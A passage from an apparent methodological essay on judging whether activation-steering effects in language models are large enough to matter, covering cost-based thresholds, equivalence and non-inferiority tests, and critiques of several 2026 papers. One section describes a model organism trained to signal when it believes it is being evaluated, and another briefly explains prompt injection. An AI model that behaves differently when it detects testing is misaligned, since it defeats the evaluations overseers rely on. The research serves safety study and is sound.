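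The result also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested broad targets, such as sounding enthusiastic, and narrow ones, such as using the word "hooray". They combined ratings of concept, instruction following and fluency into a score from 0 to 4. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with difference in means averaged 3.00 on broad targets, about the same as prompting at 2.96. On narrow targets, it averaged 0.09, while prompting averaged 3.12. (These averages come from the paper's results table. Its text gives somewhat lower ones for steering, such as 2.76 on broad targets.) Many of the AxBench concepts are narrow, which Xu and colleagues think helps explain why prompting did so well there. For a target like "hooray", a line of ordinary code that appends the word may be a simpler alternative than a prompt.

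The low SAE scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose and labeled the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. SAE steering with these features came close to the published LoRA score on the same benchmark. It still trailed prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

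### Which prompt to compare with

A steering vector looks better when it is compared with a weak prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) whenever it took a prompt to be a test. They then tried to make it do this less often with two prompts and with a steering vector.

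| Questions (% of replies with §) | No intervention | Prompt: this is deployment | Prompt: this is not an evaluation | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH, reasoning | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat, real users' conversations | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

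The vector beats the first prompt and loses to the second on all four sets of questions. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the first prompt is weak because a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time. Researchers might not anticipate this problem, so they should try several wordings on separate questions and compare the vector with the best one.

A steering vector that works less well than a prompt may still be worth adding to the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It followed 72.5% of the instructions when they were written in the prompt and 62.8% when a single-layer version of their steering method replaced them. With both together it followed 89.8%, while the text's coherence rating fell from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100. On Gemma 2 9B, steering alone also did worse than the prompt, but adding it to the prompt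 raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. A team that will keep its prompt anyway should therefore base the threshold on how much steering improves on the prompt alone.

#### Where a prompt is no substitute

Prompting is sometimes not a real alternative to steering. An attacker can override the developer's instructions by hiding text in a document the model reads, which is known as prompt injection. If steering is meant to protect against this, the fair test is to attack both the prompted and the steered model and compare the results. Prompts also have no strength setting, so they are a poor choice when a team needs to control how strongly a behavior appears. And a tester who wants to know how a model acts when it believes it is deployed can't fully rely on a prompt that says it is, because the model might recognize the prompt as part of a test.

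Jørgensen and Hansen object instead that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters little for a product, where only the result counts. It is valid when researchers use steering to find out what a feature does, because a prompt that makes the model mention baseball doesn't show which feature represents baseball.

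### What the change is worth

A threshold based on harm depends on how often the behavior occurs, how many conversations there are and how much harm each bad reply does. With a million conversations a day, reducing the rate of bad replies by 0.1 percentage points prevents 1,000 of them daily. If those replies would have given dangerous medical advice, the steering vector that prevents them could be among the most valuable changes a company makes all year. Making the same number of replies open with a cheerful greeting would have little value.

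Let $N$ be the number of conversations a day, $K$ the daily cost of the intervention and $h$ the harm done by one bad reply, in the same currency as $K$. Steering may also spoil some other replies. If it does so in a share $s$ of conversations, at a cost of $g$ each, the smallest worthwhile fall in the rate is

$$\Delta_{\min} = \frac{K/N + s\,g}{h}$$

Suppose that steering costs $500 a day to run and maintain, and that it spoils nothing.

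| Case | Conversations a day | Value per reply changed | Smallest worthwhile change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, large company | 1,000,000 | $2 | 0.025 points |
| Wrong answers, small company | 1,000 | $2 | 25 points |
| Cheerful greetings, large company | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | 50 points |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 2,000, although the intervention costs the same in every case. Side effects also count. If steering makes 1% of the large company's replies slightly worse, at five cents each, that costs another $500 a day and doubles its threshold to 0.05 points. (How much loss to accept in other abilities needs a threshold of its own.)

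Psychologists and economists already set thresholds by weighing costs against benefits. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, describes an analysis of cognitive training for drivers over 75. The training cost $247.50 per driver, an accident cost $22,000 and the probability of an accident was 7.1%. The analysis found that training every driver was worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a collision by at least 25%. Dividing the training cost by the expected accident cost of $1,562 per driver gives a lower threshold, about 16%. The 25% threshold is probably higher because the analysis also considered a cheaper alternative, training drivers only after a screening test.

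The large company could also use a prompt, which is cheaper. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* average 93 tokens, and one of that length would add 93 million tokens a day, costing about $9 at an assumed ten cents per million. If the prompt lowers the rate of wrong answers by 0.08 points and the vector lowers it by 0.10, the vector prevents 200 more wrong answers a day, worth $400, but costs $491 more. The company should therefore choose the prompt, even though the vector's reduction is four times the 0.025-point threshold for using the vector on its own.

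The cost of a wrong answer, $h$, is the hardest number to estimate. A company that counts only refunds and complaints will set it lower than its customers would, and so require a larger change before it acts. For serious harms, it may be more honest to give a range. If a wrong answer costs between $0.50 and $20, the large company's threshold is between 0.1 and 0.0025 points, so a vector that achieves 0.2 points is worthwhile at either end.

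### What a theory requires

Researchers who study how a model works may not care about any of these costs, so their threshold should come from the claim they want to test. Lakens's chapter gives an example from evolutionary psychology. According to one theory, women's faces redden slightly during the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle as a signal to men. Burriss and colleagues measured 22 women and found that their faces did redden, but by less than the naked eye can detect. This result counted against the theory even though the change was in the predicted direction, because men couldn't see it and so couldn't respond to it.

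Different claims about steering also require effects of different sizes. Suppose adding a vector raises the probability of corrigible answers by 1.5 percentage points, while random vectors of equal size change it by no more than 0.3 points in either direction. Suppose also that subtracting the vector lowers the probability by about as much, and that the vector doesn't change other behaviors. This would be good evidence that the direction plays some causal role in corrigibility, but no evidence that anyone can control corrigibility with it, since at best 15 more answers in 1,000 would be corrigible.

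The threshold for a causal role is therefore low but above zero. The chapter describes what psychologists call the crud factor, the many weak correlations that are real but have nothing to do with the theory under test. Because of it, some researchers test whether a correlation exceeds 0.1 instead of zero. Steering has a similar problem because random directions also shift behavior. In the SteerCheck experiment, those shifts were about a quarter the size of the intended vector's effect. To support a causal claim, an effect has to be larger than the shifts from random directions, and the claim is stronger if the effect is also specific to the behavior.

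A direction can also detect a concept well but barely steer the model toward it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. When they added the probe's direction to the model's activations to put the concept into its replies, the steering scored 0.098 out of 2.

### The case for small effects

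The best argument for taking small effects seriously is that a demanding threshold can lead researchers to abandon a method before it matures. On Gemma 2 2B, difference in means scored 0.178 at the layer where most later work compares methods. Anyone who required steering to match prompting's score of 0.731 would have given up on it in early 2025. Within a year and a half, A-PSR, which also adds vectors to activations, reached 0.871 on the same concepts.

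When a direction is added at a single layer, a small effect on the output can also understate how much that direction matters in the model's normal operation. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations with those produced by a prompt. Single-layer steering moved the activations far from the prompted ones at the layer where it was applied, but the gap narrowed in later layers, which suggests that the model partly undoes the change.

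The practical case is just as strong because models produce so many replies. Once a vector exists, running it may cost very little, so even a tiny reduction in a serious harm can justify using it. In the earlier example, a company that discards such a vector because no user would notice the difference accepts 1,000 avoidable bad replies a day. Small gains from different interventions may also add up, but the interventions could interfere with each other, so someone has to test them together.

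These are good reasons to publish small effects and to keep working on the methods behind them, but they don't make every small effect a success. Lakens points out in his chapter that if any effect in the right direction supports a theory, no feasible study can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the true effect is a bit smaller than the last study could detect. A paper that reports a one-point shift needs more than a remark that small effects can matter. It needs to give a rate, a volume and a harm if it argues from volume, and controls if it argues from mechanism.

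### Choosing the threshold and writing it down

A team can settle most of this in an afternoon, before it looks at any test results.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, naming the model, the kind of prompts, the behavior and the decision that depends on it. "Steering reduces flattery" is too vague. "Adding this vector to our support bot is worth its cost" is specific enough.
2. Pick the ground that fits the claim. A causal role calls for control vectors, a visible change for readers' judgments, a deployment decision for costs, and a claim to replace a prompt for the best prompt available.
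3. Measure the reference on prompts kept apart from the final test. Try several wordings, and give the prompt about as many attempts as the vector.
4. State the threshold in the units of the score, such as points or replies per 1,000, and not in standard deviations.
5. Check that the planned number of prompts can detect a change of that size. To detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% with 80% power takes about 70,000 replies with steering and as many without.
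6. Record the threshold, the reasons for it and any assumed costs in a dated file that nobody can quietly alter. If the threshold has to change later, keep the old one and explain why.

Suppose the company with the flattering support bot does this and gets four different numbers. All four are invented, and only the 12 points appeared in the earlier example.

| Ground | Required fall in flattery score | Claim it supports |
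|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 3 points | The vector's direction affects flattery |
| Cost | 4 points | Steering is worth paying for if no prompt is possible |
| Customers' judgments | 12 points | Customers recognize the difference |
| Best prompt | 15 points | Steering can replace the prompt |

If the vector lowers the score by 13 points, with a narrow interval around that figure, it meets the first three thresholds and misses the fourth. The company shouldn't average the four thresholds, because each applies to a different claim. If it reports success using the lowest one, it should say which claim it means. When a claim combines several others, such as "customers notice, and it beats the prompt", the vector has to meet the highest of their thresholds.

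Two grounds can also give different thresholds for the same claim, often because someone had to guess a cost. The company might put the cost threshold at 4 points under one reasonable assumption and 9 under another. It should then record both, and call the vector worthwhile only if its effect is clearly above 9 and not worthwhile only if the effect is clearly below 4. Otherwise, the result is undecided until the company learns more about the cost.

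Researchers replicating a study often find that the original paper gives no threshold. Lakens's chapter describes a stopgap from Simonsohn: use the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For a steering test on 50 prompts, that is about 0.22 times the standard deviation of the per-prompt changes. If a larger study can rule out an effect of that size, the original test was too small to have established any smaller effect that remains. A smaller effect could still matter, but anyone who claims it does would have to explain why.

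## Testing a result against the threshold

An ordinary significance test only compares an effect with zero, so it can't establish whether the effect reaches the threshold a team has recorded. Tests that can establish this use the same arithmetic with the threshold in place of zero. They can also show that an effect is too small to matter.

Suppose a team tests a steering vector on 500 prompts that tempt a model to agree with a user's mistake, and collects one reply to each prompt with steering and one without. The share of sycophantic replies is 40% without steering and 34% with it, a net drop of 30 replies. With steering, the reply changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic on 50 prompts and the other way on 20.

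With $b$ prompts changing as intended, $c$ changing the other way and $n$ prompts in all, the standard error of the fall is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{50 + 20 - 30^2/500}}{500} = 0.0165$$

or 1.65 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 9.2 points, so the fall is clearly greater than zero.

This formula requires each prompt to appear in both conditions. If the team treated the replies as two unrelated samples of 500, the standard error would be 3.05 points and the interval would run from 0 to 12. Readers who see only the two percentages can compute only this wider interval, so a paper should also give the number of prompts that changed in each direction.

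### Testing for an effect that is large enough

A minimum-effect test starts from the assumption that the effect is no larger than the threshold and asks whether the data contradict it. If $\delta$ is the true fall, $\hat\delta$ the observed one and $\Delta$ the threshold, then

$$H_0: \delta \le \Delta \qquad H_1: \delta > \Delta \qquad z = \frac{\hat\delta - \Delta}{SE}$$

The team rejects $H_0$ at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.645. With a threshold of 2 points, $z$ is (6 − 2)/1.65 = 2.42, so the effect is large enough. With a threshold of 5 points, $z$ is only 0.61, so the result is inconclusive. The observed fall is above 5 points, but if the true fall were exactly 5, a study of this size would show a fall of 6 or more about 27% of the time.

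As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out, a result that passes this test is both statistically and practically significant, so nobody has to argue about its importance afterwards. That holds only if the threshold was sensible.

### Testing for an effect that is too small

With a threshold of 10 points, the observed fall is obviously not large enough, but the team may want to know whether it can rule out a true fall of 10. An equivalence test does this. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), came out of research comparing drugs. It tests the effect against a margin on each side of zero:

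$$H_{01}: \delta \le -\Delta \qquad z_L = \frac{\hat\delta + \Delta}{SE}$$

$$H_{02}: \delta \ge \Delta \qquad z_U = \frac{\hat\delta - \Delta}{SE}$$

The team has to reject both hypotheses, which at the 5% level requires $z_L$ above 1.645 and $z_U$ below −1.645. The values are 9.69 and −2.42, so the true fall is smaller than 10 points. The interval also excludes zero, so the effect is real but too small to meet the threshold. Neither test needs a correction for multiple testing, because the true effect can't lie beyond both margins at once.

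A team that only wants to show that a vector doesn't reduce sycophancy enough can stop after testing $H_{02}$. But a vector that raised sycophancy by 20 points would also pass that test, so a team that wants to call an effect negligible needs both tests.

### Reading the verdict from an interval

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answers without any $z$ values, because it leaves 5% in each tail. In the example it runs from 3.3 to 8.7 points. The effect is large enough for any threshold below 3.3 and too small for any threshold above 8.7, and the result is undecided for thresholds in between. Readers who disagree with the team's threshold can therefore apply their own.

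| Verdict | Position of the 90% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough | Entirely above the threshold | 3.3 to 8.7, threshold 2 |
| Real but too small | Above zero and below the threshold | 3.3 to 8.7, threshold 10 |
| No effect that matters | Includes zero and stays within the threshold on both sides | −2.1 to 2.9, threshold 5 |
| Undecided | Includes the threshold | 3.3 to 8.7, threshold 5 |

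The third row is for another imaginary vector, which changed the model's behavior as intended on 30 prompts and in the opposite direction on 28. Researchers normally use the 95% interval for the comparison with zero, but using it would not change the result in any of these cases. If the whole interval is below zero, the vector has moved behavior in the wrong direction, and comparing the interval with the negative of the threshold shows whether the change is large enough to matter.

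### Why a non-significant result doesn't prove absence

Suppose the team had used only 50 prompts, with 5 changing as intended and 2 the other way. The fall is again 6 points, but the standard error is now 5.2 points, the 95% interval runs from −4.2 to 16.2, and the p-value is about 0.25. These figures are rough because only seven prompts changed, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.45. The data are compatible with a fall of 15 points, which would be large enough under any of the three thresholds, and also with a small rise. The result is therefore undecided for all three thresholds, and it would be a mistake to report that steering had no effect on sycophancy.

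In an example from Lakens's chapter, researchers make a similar mistake. They have people carry heavy boxes to tire them out, and want to show that this doesn't also change their mood. With 15 people in each group, positive mood differs by 0.32 points (p = 0.42), and the researchers conclude that mood did not differ. But if half a point is the smallest difference that matters, the data don't support that conclusion, because the 90% interval, from −0.99 to 0.35, includes differences larger than half a point. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval narrows to between −0.498 and −0.142. The difference is now statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the equivalence test also narrowly succeeds (p = 0.048), so the larger study does support the claim that any change in mood was too small to matter.

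### How many prompts it takes

Tests against a threshold usually need far more data than tests against zero. For the paired design in the example, the number of prompts that gives a minimum-effect test an 80% chance of success is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{(\delta - \Delta)^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts that change in either direction. In the example $q$ is 14%. The first three rows below use this formula. For the last two, the factor on the left rises from 6.18 to 8.56, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

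| What the team wants to show | True effect (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 0 | 8 | 130 |
| Larger than 5 | 8 | 920 |
| Larger than 5 | 6 | 8,400 |
| Within 5 of zero | 0 | 480 |
| Within 2 of zero | 0 | 3,000 |

The number of prompts needed to show that an effect exceeds a threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance between them. A true effect of 8 points is 8 points from zero but only 3 from a threshold of 5, so showing that it exceeds the threshold takes about seven times as many prompts as showing that it exceeds zero. If the true effect is 6 points, the team would need 8,400 prompts to show that it is above 5. Hardly any team would run that many, and it might be more sensible to report the result as undecided or look for a better steering vector.

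The number of prompts needed also depends on how many prompts give a different result after the intervention. If a vector reduces sycophancy by 8 points but changes the result on 30% of prompts, the requirement in the second row rises from 920 to about 2,000. Some of those changes may be due to chance, which the team can reduce by averaging several replies to each prompt. It then calculates the standard error from the standard deviation of the per-prompt changes, and the tests work as before.

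### Related prompts

These calculations treat the 500 prompts as independent, but many test sets contain several versions of each question. Miller's clustered standard errors account for this in a model's average score, and the same correction applies to a steering effect.

Say that the team's 500 prompts are really 100 topics with five wordings each. Let $m$ be the number of prompts per topic and $\rho$ the correlation between the changes within a topic. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor known as the design effect:

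$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.4, $D$ is 2.6, and the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 192 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.65 to 2.66 points, and the 90% interval widens to between 1.6 and 10.4. All three thresholds now lie inside the interval, so the team can still say that the effect is greater than zero, but not that it is above 2 points or below 10. To distinguish a true 8-point effect from a 5-point threshold, the team would need about 2,400 prompts on 480 topics, instead of 920 independent prompts.

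The team can use a cluster bootstrap to find the interval without estimating $\rho$. It draws 100 topics at random from its list, allowing repeats, and keeps all five wordings of each topic it draws. It calculates the fall in sycophancy for that sample, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results is the interval.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied how steering changes how likely a model is to propose harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighborhoods. Each condition has 800 replies, drawn from 40 scenarios in five languages with four replies each. They resample whole families of related scenarios, including every translation and repeated reply, so the intervals reflect at most 40 independent cases. Resampling the 800 replies individually would have made the estimates look much more precise than they are.

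### Margins in recent language-model research

Several 2026 papers on language models use equivalence tests, and they justify their margins in very different ways.

#### Five points, because another gap is larger

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate how faithfully ten models' answers matched expert references. Two models deviated from the references by 47% and 49%, and the other eight by 78% to 81%. To show that the eight were equivalent, the researchers chose a margin of 5 points. They reasoned that the gap between the two groups was 30 to 48 points in every subject area, so a 5-point difference would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. (Their own results put the gap at only 19 points for specialist knowledge.)

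A 5-point difference can still matter when there is a bigger difference elsewhere. Someone who has to choose among the eight, perhaps because the other two cost too much, may well care about 5 points. The argument would also give a different margin if the best models had been worse, even with the eight unchanged.

All 28 pairs of models passed at a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed at 3 points. Aledhari and colleagues say they used an unpaired test on the 62 questions, but that test could not have produced these results. The intervals they publish for each model imply an unpaired 90% interval of about −0.8 to 6.6 points for the difference between DeepSeek and Llama, which extends well past the 5-point margin. The conclusion may still be right, because the eight models tend to do badly on the same questions, with correlations of at least 0.85, so a question-by-question comparison would be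 precise enough to produce the published results.

#### Three points on a 100-point scale

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professional translators who score a translated document notice when its passages come from different translation systems. It used a margin of 3 points out of 100 because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. Both reasons are distribution-based, so they concern noise rather than what a 3-point difference would mean to anyone.

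Coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower than patchwork ones, with a 90% interval from 2.05 points lower to 0.04 higher, so the verdict is "no effect that matters". Another comparison showed an effect that is real but too small to matter. Passages scored on their own got 1.09 points less than passages in patchwork documents, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.65 points less.

The researchers also set margins for automatic metrics based on the length of each scale, using 0.05 for scales from 0 to 1. The best and worst of the nine translation systems differ by only 0.056 on COMETKiwi, one of these metrics, so almost any two systems would count as equivalent under a 0.05 margin. The conclusion still holds because the measured interval is much narrower, from −0.006 to 0.007. But a margin set as a percentage of the scale can be meaningless if real scores occupy only a small part of it.

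#### Half a category for unlearning

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained small Llama models on Dutch literature and then applied unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the influence of part of a model's training data. A judge model rated the similarity between the models' stories and the originals on five levels, spaced 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin was 0.1, or half a level. A margin in levels is easier to interpret than a fraction of a standard deviation, since anyone can read the descriptions of the levels. But an average change of half a level can mean that half the stories moved by a full level, which might matter to a copyright holder.

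The researchers used equivalence tests to check whether unlearning had returned the models to their state before training. When the tests failed, they concluded that the models were still noticeably more similar to the books than the original models had been. But a failed equivalence test doesn't show a difference, just as a failed significance test doesn't show that there is none. Also, the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, although their text says it compares them with the original models.

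Readers can still work out the right verdicts from that table. Where the score fell, subtracting the equivalence test's p-value from 1 gives the minimum-effect p-value, which tests whether the fall is larger than the margin of 0.1. For exact copying in English, the score fell by 0.45 and the equivalence p-value is 0.99, so the minimum-effect p-value is 0.01 and the fall is clearly larger than the margin. For world-building in English, the score fell by 0.08 and the equivalence p-value is 0.30, so neither test establishes whether the fall is larger or smaller than the margin. Of the 18 comparisons in the table, 3 show a change larger than the margin and 15 are undecided.

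#### The tightest margin the data support

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoided choosing a margin. The study altered the internal activations of eight open models and prompted them to report whether anything in their computation had changed. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model reports a change more strongly on an altered run than on an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest experiment, which had 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007.

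With that many pairs, even this tiny advantage is statistically significant. Measured as $d'$, another index of how well the reports separate the two kinds of run, it was 0.0039, with a 95% interval from 0.0017 to 0.0062. Ferrara therefore turned the equivalence test around and calculated the smallest margin that the data would pass:

$$\delta_{\min} = \widehat{\text{AUROC}} - 0.5 + 1.645\,SE$$

The smallest margin at which the data passed the test at the 5% level was 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. They passed at 0.15 points (p < 0.0001) but not at 0.10 (p = 0.081). In the sycophancy example, the smallest passing margin is 8.7 points, the upper end of the 90% interval.

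Researchers can report a bound like this without defending a margin, but they still need a threshold to judge whether the effect matters. Ferrara argues that an advantage of a tenth of a point is useless because it would put about one more case in a thousand in the right order. That is convincing, since any threshold a monitoring team might choose would be far higher. A bound of 8.7 points of sycophancy is less helpful because sensible people could set the threshold above or below it.

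The bound also covers only sampling error. Some models gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and Ferrara left those runs out. Counting them as reports of no change would have moved $d'$ from 0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 28 times the width of the 95% interval. A steering team that reports a tight bound should also rescore its results under any other reasonable rule, such as counting empty or garbled replies as failures.

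#### Checking that the test could have found an effect

An equivalence test, unlike a significance test, can succeed because the measurement is poor. If a judge model gives every reply the same score, the test will show any steering vector to be equivalent to no steering, with a very narrow interval. Researchers therefore need to show that their measure would have detected a difference if there had been one.

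Ferrara trained one model to report the alterations, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the procedure could detect a model that notices. In the translation study, three readers compared 102 pairs of passages and picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time. Readers could therefore see the incoherence, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring procedure gives people no good way to record it. Without that comparison, someone might have taken the equal scores as evidence that incoherence doesn't matter to readers.

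If the judge finds no effect from the sycophancy vector, researchers could test the judge on a prompt that reduces sycophancy by a known amount. If it misses the prompt's effect too, its result for the vector is not evidence that the vector failed.

### Margins chosen after the results

Some researchers choose the margin only after they have seen the data. The sycophancy team, whose interval runs from 3.3 to 8.7 points, could then decide that 3 points is enough and report that the change is significantly larger than that. A rival could decide that anything under 9 points is negligible and report that the same change is significantly smaller than 9.

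Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme case of choosing the margin after seeing the data. A researcher finds a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5, then sets the margin at 0.51. This procedure always finds equivalence, even when there is none, so it no longer limits false claims to at most 5%. Their simulations show that the error rate depends on how closely the margin follows the data. If the two are independent, the rate stays at or below 5%. On this view, when the margin is set matters less than whether the results could have influenced it.

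Suppose a steering paper reports a change of 2 points with a 90% interval from −2.5 to 6.5, and a reviewer then asks for an equivalence test. The researchers add a margin of 7 points, and the test succeeds. They may have had a good reason for choosing 7, but they probably wouldn't have chosen 6, because the test would have failed. Readers can't tell whether the researchers chose 7 on its merits or because it let the test succeed.

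#### Tightening and loosening

European drug regulators let researchers narrow an equivalence range after seeing the result, but not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson discuss an example from the regulators' 2001 guidance, in which a trial compares how much of a drug the body absorbs from two formulations. The ratio has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. If its confidence interval turns out to be 0.90 to 1.15, the researchers may claim that narrower range. If the interval is 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the limits to fit it.

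The opposite rule applies to a minimum-effect test. A team may raise its threshold after seeing the results but not lower it, because in both kinds of test a change is safe only if it makes the claim harder to support.

Allowing researchers to tighten the margin could encourage them to register the widest one they can get away with and shrink it later. Ng, whom Campbell and Gustafson cite, also showed that a claim at the narrowest margin the data allow is fragile, even though it doesn't raise the error rate. If the true fall in sycophancy is 6 points and the team repeats its study with 500 new prompts, the new interval will end below 8.7 only about half the time. The bound of 0.11 points in the introspection study is fragile in the same way, so the looser bound of 0.15 is safer to quote.

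#### When regulators accept a late margin

Two trials tested whether the blood thinner ximelagatran was not much worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and other clots. Researchers fixed the margin at 2 percentage points in advance, and the drug met it in both trials. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judged the margin too generous and also worried about liver damage. The agency refused to approve the drug.

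A trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza had no such margin because its makers had hoped to show that Afrezza was better than the comparison drug. It wasn't better, but the FDA's reviewer applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a standard measure of blood sugar. The interval ended at 0.3, so the agency accepted that Afrezza was not meaningfully worse.

The regulators were right to care more about where a margin came from than about when someone wrote it down. A margin fixed in advance can still be too loose, as with ximelagatran. Afrezza's late margin was acceptable because it was already standard for insulins, so the trial's results couldn't have influenced it. Steering and editing research has no such standard margins. Until it does, researchers will usually have made up a late margin after seeing their results, so it deserves much less trust.

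Departures from a plan can also be harder to spot than a new margin. Kim and colleagues had decided in advance to count two rankings of the translation systems as agreeing if a measure of rank agreement was at least 0.667. The estimate was 0.778, but its interval ran from 0.54 to 0.91, so the result was undecided by their own rule. They then treated another analysis, which groups systems that are statistically tied, as the main evidence. They had a fair reason, since the pairs that swapped places already had nearly equal scores, and they explain this in an appendix. But in the abstract they call the rankings statistically equivalent without qualification.

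A team that forgot to set a threshold can still publish the 90% interval and state the range of thresholds for which each verdict holds. It can also ask people who haven't seen the results, such as the product team that would use the vector, how large a fall they would need. If they say 2 points, the sycophancy team has a respectable case for success, but if they say 5, it needs to test more prompts, with the threshold now set in advance.

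## Side effects: how much loss is acceptable

A steering vector that reduces sycophancy by the required amount may also make the model worse at arithmetic or less willing to answer harmless questions. To claim success, researchers therefore have to show that the intervention changed the target behavior enough without changing other behavior too much. They need to set a maximum acceptable loss and test whether the loss stays within it.

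### The non-inferiority test

Suppose a team will accept a loss of up to 3 points of accuracy on some benchmark. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large and asks whether the data contradict it. It is the half of an equivalence test that guards against a fall. If $\hat d$ is the observed change in accuracy and $\varepsilon$ the margin, the test uses

$$z = \frac{\hat d + \varepsilon}{SE}$$

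The loss is small enough if $z$ is above 1.645, which means the 90% interval lies entirely above $-\varepsilon$. The other half of the equivalence test, which checks that accuracy hasn't risen too much, is unnecessary because a gain in accuracy is acceptable.

Many researchers report instead that accuracy didn't drop significantly, which is a weak safeguard on a small benchmark. For example, steering might turn 10 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones on a 64-question benchmark. Accuracy would fall by 9.4 points, but the 95% interval would run from a loss of 20.6 points to a gain of 1.9, so the drop wouldn't be significant. The steering would clearly fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, as it should. Using fewer questions makes it easier to find "no significant drop" and harder to show non-inferiority.

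*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which covers detecting lost accuracy in optimized models, recommends the more sensitive exact one-sided McNemar test. The test uses only the questions whose result changed and calculates how often coin tosses would produce at least as many changes from right to wrong. In the example, 10 changes from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right give a p-value of 0.09, so even this test misses the loss. The test can show that a model got worse, but a model that passes may still have lost some accuracy.

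Showing that steering causes only a small loss in accuracy takes many test questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions but leaves overall accuracy the same, a team needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss, 690 for 3 points and 6,200 for 1 point.

The margin itself can come from the earlier cost formula. Solving that formula for the share of replies that steering may spoil gives

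$$s_{\max} = \frac{h\Delta - K/N}{g}$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall in the rate of bad replies. For the large company, a wrong answer cost \$2, a spoiled reply 5 cents, and steering \$500 a day over a million conversations. If the vector lowers the rate of wrong answers by 0.10 points, it can spoil up to 3% of replies before it costs more than it saves. If it lowers the rate by only 0.05 points, the limit is 1%. The acceptable loss depends on the gain, so a fixed budget of 3 points for every intervention is only a convention.

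### Steering on a loss budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) allows a margin of loss when choosing the steering strength. The study covers four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and the seven behaviors from the CAA paper, each steered in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations.

For each behavior, Raj built CAA vectors from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer with the largest effect. Raj then tried multipliers from −2 to 2 at that layer. A multiplier qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within an allowed loss of 1, 3 or 5 points on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). This is a non-inferiority test on all three benchmarks at once. Raj chose the qualifying multiplier with the largest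 gain in the behavior, or zero if none helped.

Raj then froze every setting and tested it on new questions. A nonzero setting passed if its gain was still significantly above zero and its losses again stayed within the budget.

| Loss budget (points) | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
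| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The average behavioral gain was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Of the 24 nonzero settings selected under the 1-point budget, 23 kept their gain on the new questions, but only 9 had losses within the budget.

Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. The new benchmark sets had 1,172 to 1,500 questions each. A vector that changed 5% of the answers with no net loss would have about even odds of passing a 1-point test on one such set, and it has to pass on three. The low survival rate therefore shows that a 1-point claim is hard to establish with this many questions, not that most of these vectors lower scores by more than a point.

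The gains depend on the direction of the vectors. Over the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the intended vectors produced a mean gain of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). Raj compared them with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from randomly swapped example pairs, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the intended vectors did. The average gain from each kind of control was between −0.011 and 0.014 on every model. On Llama 3.1, however, the intended vector scored above the 97.5th percentile of the swapped-pair vectors in only 53% of settings.

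#### Outside the protected benchmarks

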